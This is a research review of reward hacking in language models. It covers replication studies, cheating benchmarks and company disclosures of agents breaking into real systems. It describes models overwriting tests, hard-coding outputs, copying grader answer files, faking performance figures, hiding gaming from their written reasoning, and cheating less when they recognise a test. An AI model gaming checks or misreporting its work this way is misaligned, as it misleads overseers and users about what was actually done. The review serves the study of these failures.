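Anthropic helped the model find the loopholes, either by describing the exploits in the prompt or by first training the model on synthetic documents about them. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without this help. Anthropic's study is therefore good evidence that a large model can learn to game real production verifiers, but weak evidence about how soon it would do so unaided.

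Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because they have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced it at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026) with four open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming-contest problems whose verifier had three known loopholes. Passing the tests earned 4 points and using the required reasoning format earned 1.

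| How the model learned about the exploits | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt described them and told the model not to use them | Learned to game in most runs | Learned to game in most runs |
| Synthetic documents only, two runs per model | Learned to game | Did not learn to game |
| Both documents and prompt, two runs per model | Learned to game | Learned to game |

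The second row shows that a model's rate of gaming before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to its rate afterward. The documents had taught the Olmo models what the exploits were but had mostly not made them more likely to use one. The models still went on to game the verifier during reinforcement learning, much like the two models in Countdown-Code that had been primed with a few gaming examples.

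Knowing about an exploit wasn't enough to make the GPT-OSS models game the checker. The prompt probably made them try the exploits often enough for training to reinforce them. Size doesn't explain why the 32-billion-parameter Olmo learned to game the checker and the GPT-OSS models did not, since one GPT-OSS model is smaller than Olmo and the other is larger. Differences in earlier training might explain it. The GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full training, whereas in this setting Golechha and colleagues started from Olmo models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

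These results don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. Golechha and colleagues removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try, so a 7-billion-parameter model must have earned few honest rewards. In the small-model experiments, gaming took over most readily when honest rewards were scarce. Golechha's team also got consistent gaming only after changing the training data and speeding up their system.

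In one run, the larger Olmo model learned to game the tests and later stopped, so testing only the final version would not have revealed the earlier gaming. The same model also often gamed the tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning, especially when the KL penalty was strong.

### Larger models and more varied loopholes

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. They never told the models that exploits existed or gave them documents about exploits. The training tasks included existing sets of software repair and programming problems, and new environments built to have many different loopholes. The researchers used no KL penalty and ordered the tasks in a way that encouraged exploration.

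Both models reliably learned to game, and both found their first exploits fairly easily. Kimi gamed less at the start and was harder to train. In one set of software repairs, it never found an exploit, although making the test framework skip every test would have worked. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that poorly chosen training settings held Kimi back, so the difference is weak evidence that larger models resist gaming.

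The GPT-OSS result is more surprising, because the same 120-billion-parameter model had failed to learn to game the checker in the replication, even after it was given information about the exploits. The two projects used different tasks, task orders and training code, so comparing them can't identify which of these differences mattered. The results do show that a model's failure to game the checker in one training setup does not reliably predict its behavior in another.

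The result also differs from EleutherAI's, in which smaller Qwen3 models barely learned to game 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. Variety alone evidently doesn't prevent gaming. Yudelson and Ivanov had designed one environment so that no single exploit would work on every task, but both models found one anyway, by replacing a system program that the tests relied on. This exploit didn't become dominant, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run.

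Most of the gaming in that environment used narrower methods. GPT-OSS usually overwrote the tests or read the expected outputs and returned them, while Kimi usually hard-coded the outputs. Each method has to be adapted somewhat to the task, but that is much easier than finding a separate bug for every problem. This fits the earlier finding that gaming spreads when a model can reuse what it learns.

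The researchers also changed the prompt partway through one run, telling the model not to game the tests under any circumstances. Gaming and reward both fell, then rose again shortly afterwards. A check soon after the change would have suggested that the instruction had worked, but training still rewarded the behaviour the prompt prohibited.

GPT-OSS also became more likely to game a task outside its training set, in which it could gain by obtaining more processors than it was allowed. Yudelson and Ivanov describe this rise as steady. The rise need not match the curve on the training tasks, because a model could learn one exploit quickly while its tendency to try exploits elsewhere grew more slowly.

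Honest solutions became much rarer late in the Qwen-Turbo run described earlier. That run is closer to ordinary commercial training, but it is a single run on one company's model.

### What finished models do

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models on multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or building a machine-learning pipeline. The agents could run code and edit files, and the prompts didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Every task had an honest solution, unlike those in ImpossibleBench. A program the agents couldn't access checked the results, and a second program searched the records of each run for six kinds of exploit.

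Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A run counts if it contains an exploit, whether or not the answer is right, so these are not gaming rates in the strict sense. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. The answers were correct, so Thaman recorded both a success and an exploit.

In another run, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. It found that the submission checker never opened the trained model, so it submitted an empty file and made up the performance figures. The submission passed the visible checks but failed the hidden ones.

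The most relevant comparison for training is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3. Both have 671 billion parameters and had the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero's rate was higher than V3's in all four families of tasks.

R1-Zero's rate of gaming was 23 times V3's, but this comparison can't separate the effect of adding reinforcement learning from the effect of leaving out V3's training on worked examples. That training probably taught V3 to follow instructions and complete a task as described. Thaman describes the comparison as observational for a similar reason. A better test would measure the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the rest of its training unchanged.

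The exact rates are also somewhat uncertain. Thaman describes 40 separate task instances and 35 longer chains of tasks for each model. One exploit in 75 runs would be 1.3%, so V3's 0.6% must come from a finer count or additional runs. The automatic classifier could also have missed some exploits. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found none, but that result is consistent with exploits in up to about 6% of such runs, which is large compared with most of the reported rates.

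Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit, for example by moving the grader's files out of the agents' reach. This lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed just as many tasks as before. Since the models had not changed, most of the original exploits must have depended on easy access to a loophole.

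Models that exploited the checker at rates near zero on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that developers' later training suppresses gaming only when the model can solve the task honestly. Difficulty played a similar role during training in the small-model experiments, but the behaviour of a finished model can't confirm that the cause is the same.

### Attempts that can't succeed

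Hardening the environment can reduce successful gaming without making models less inclined to try. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested this with new software problems in an environment that kept the answers from leaking. Nearly every frontier model still tried to find the answer. Models searched the project's history for the published fix, then inspected the version-control files directly, and finally searched the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They made most of these attempts on the hardest problems.

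Under the strict definition, the gaming rate from these methods was zero because none of them could produce a passing answer. Counting attempts instead gives a much higher rate, as it did in the early steps of Wu and Tang's experiments.

Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, because in the Qwen-Turbo analysis, attempts to retrieve solutions passed more often than other attempts. But human programmers also look through a project's history when they fix bugs, and models may have picked up the habit from text about how programmers work. Gui's experiment didn't include earlier versions of the same models, so it can't show how much of the habit came from reinforcement learning.

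In cybersecurity tests, attempts to cheat often succeeded. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 tasks, each under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test system. The models solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating.

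Earlier audits found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST reported it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Differences in models, tools and detection methods could all contribute to the gap, so it doesn't show that cheating became ten times as common.

Warnings reduced cheating overall, but four models cheated more when warned. What Kouremetis calls cheat propensity fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system, so monitoring only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

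*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar result for a smaller group of models. All five frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

### The lower rates of December 2026

In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published much lower cheating rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

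| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The two Anthropic figures come from a Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026). The report mainly compares current models from different companies, although its headline describes a sharp fall in cheating. Faisal notes that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Showing a fall over time would require results for successive models from the same company. Google's three models differ in more than age, so comparing them doesn't isolate change over time either.

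Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than gaming a verifier. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. That is a serious failure, but a training environment whose verifier rewarded only freed space would teach a model different behavior from one with tests it could edit.

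An average over 25 scenarios can also hide frequent cheating in one of them. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of a single scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. A score of 4.1% could mean cheating every time in one scenario and almost never elsewhere. The low average would be of little benefit to users who gave the model that kind of task.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had identical scores on Gray Swan's test, but in peralice's tentative evaluation from November, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating occurred in two environments. Each benchmark has its own loopholes and its own rules for what counts as cheating, so neither set of percentages shows how often the models cheat in general.

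### What the companies say about their training

In the summer of 2026, both companies with the lowest rates were still concerned about problems in training environments, according to their public statements. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

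Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) attributes the incidents to failures of operational security and two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause applied to higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, most of which were back in use by the time of the statement.

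Nolan reports that both companies identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Redwood Research, an outside group that examined the OpenAI incident, described the models as seeking a high score, with no sign of a longer-term scheme. Training against flawed verifiers could produce this kind of behaviour. However, the statements include no gaming rates, so we can't tell from them how common such rewards were or whether they grew suddenly.

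In its September 2026 assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said that biased reasoning had declined across its released models, and hypothesised that updated environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training were responsible. This is a reason to expect lower rates in newer models. But Anthropic also said that its checks before release had not revealed how severe the problem was, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on those lower rates.

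### How much can a low rate reveal about training?

We can't tell from a released model's gaming rate alone how much it gamed verifiers during training. For example, three companies could each release a model that games 1% of test tasks. The first might have used sound verifiers, so its model never had anything to exploit. At the second, gaming might have reached 80% of rollouts before engineers noticed, repaired the verifiers and continued training. The third might never have repaired its flawed verifiers, but finished with a separate stage of training that rewarded honest behaviour.

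The difference matters if a loophole appears again. The second company's model might quickly return to gaming, as the model trained by Beigi and colleagues did when the flawed tests came back. The first company's model has never faced a loophole, so it might be slow to learn to exploit one, though it might also find it quickly.

Even the lowest published rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, may not be low as a starting point for further training. It is about nine times the rate at which Qwen3-4B tampered with its tests before gaming became widespread in the LeetCode experiments. The two rates come from different tasks and definitions, so they don't predict what would happen to Astra. But with 256 rollouts per step, a rate of 0.8% would produce about two examples per step that a flawed verifier could reward.

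How often a finished model cheats also depends on the test. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it and found cheating in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If a model can recognise tests without being told, its published rate may be lower than its rate in ordinary use. These results come from one environment, and the added sentence may also have acted as a hint to behave well.

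By contrast, the behaviour of other agents can raise the rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents heard that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, although they rarely did so when working alone. The models were not trained between these conditions, so the differences come entirely from context.

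Even improved models often game the checker when a task has no honest solution. Claude Mythos Preview did so on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for the model. Both rates were lower than those of all earlier Claude models on the same evaluation.

Low cheating rates in Gray Swan's scenarios offer some reassurance to someone choosing a model for similar work. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most runs, so the scenarios do give models opportunities to cheat. A model that almost never cheats in them has not brought a strong, general habit of cheating to those settings, whatever happened during its training.

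High rates of gaming show that training failed to remove the behaviour, but the model may have learned it before reinforcement learning began, from ordinary text or another model's examples. A company could check this by running the same private scenarios on versions of the model saved throughout training and rescoring the training rollouts with stronger tests. The results would show whether gaming grew during reinforcement learning, and whether a low final rate means that the model never gamed the checker during training or that later repairs removed the behaviour.
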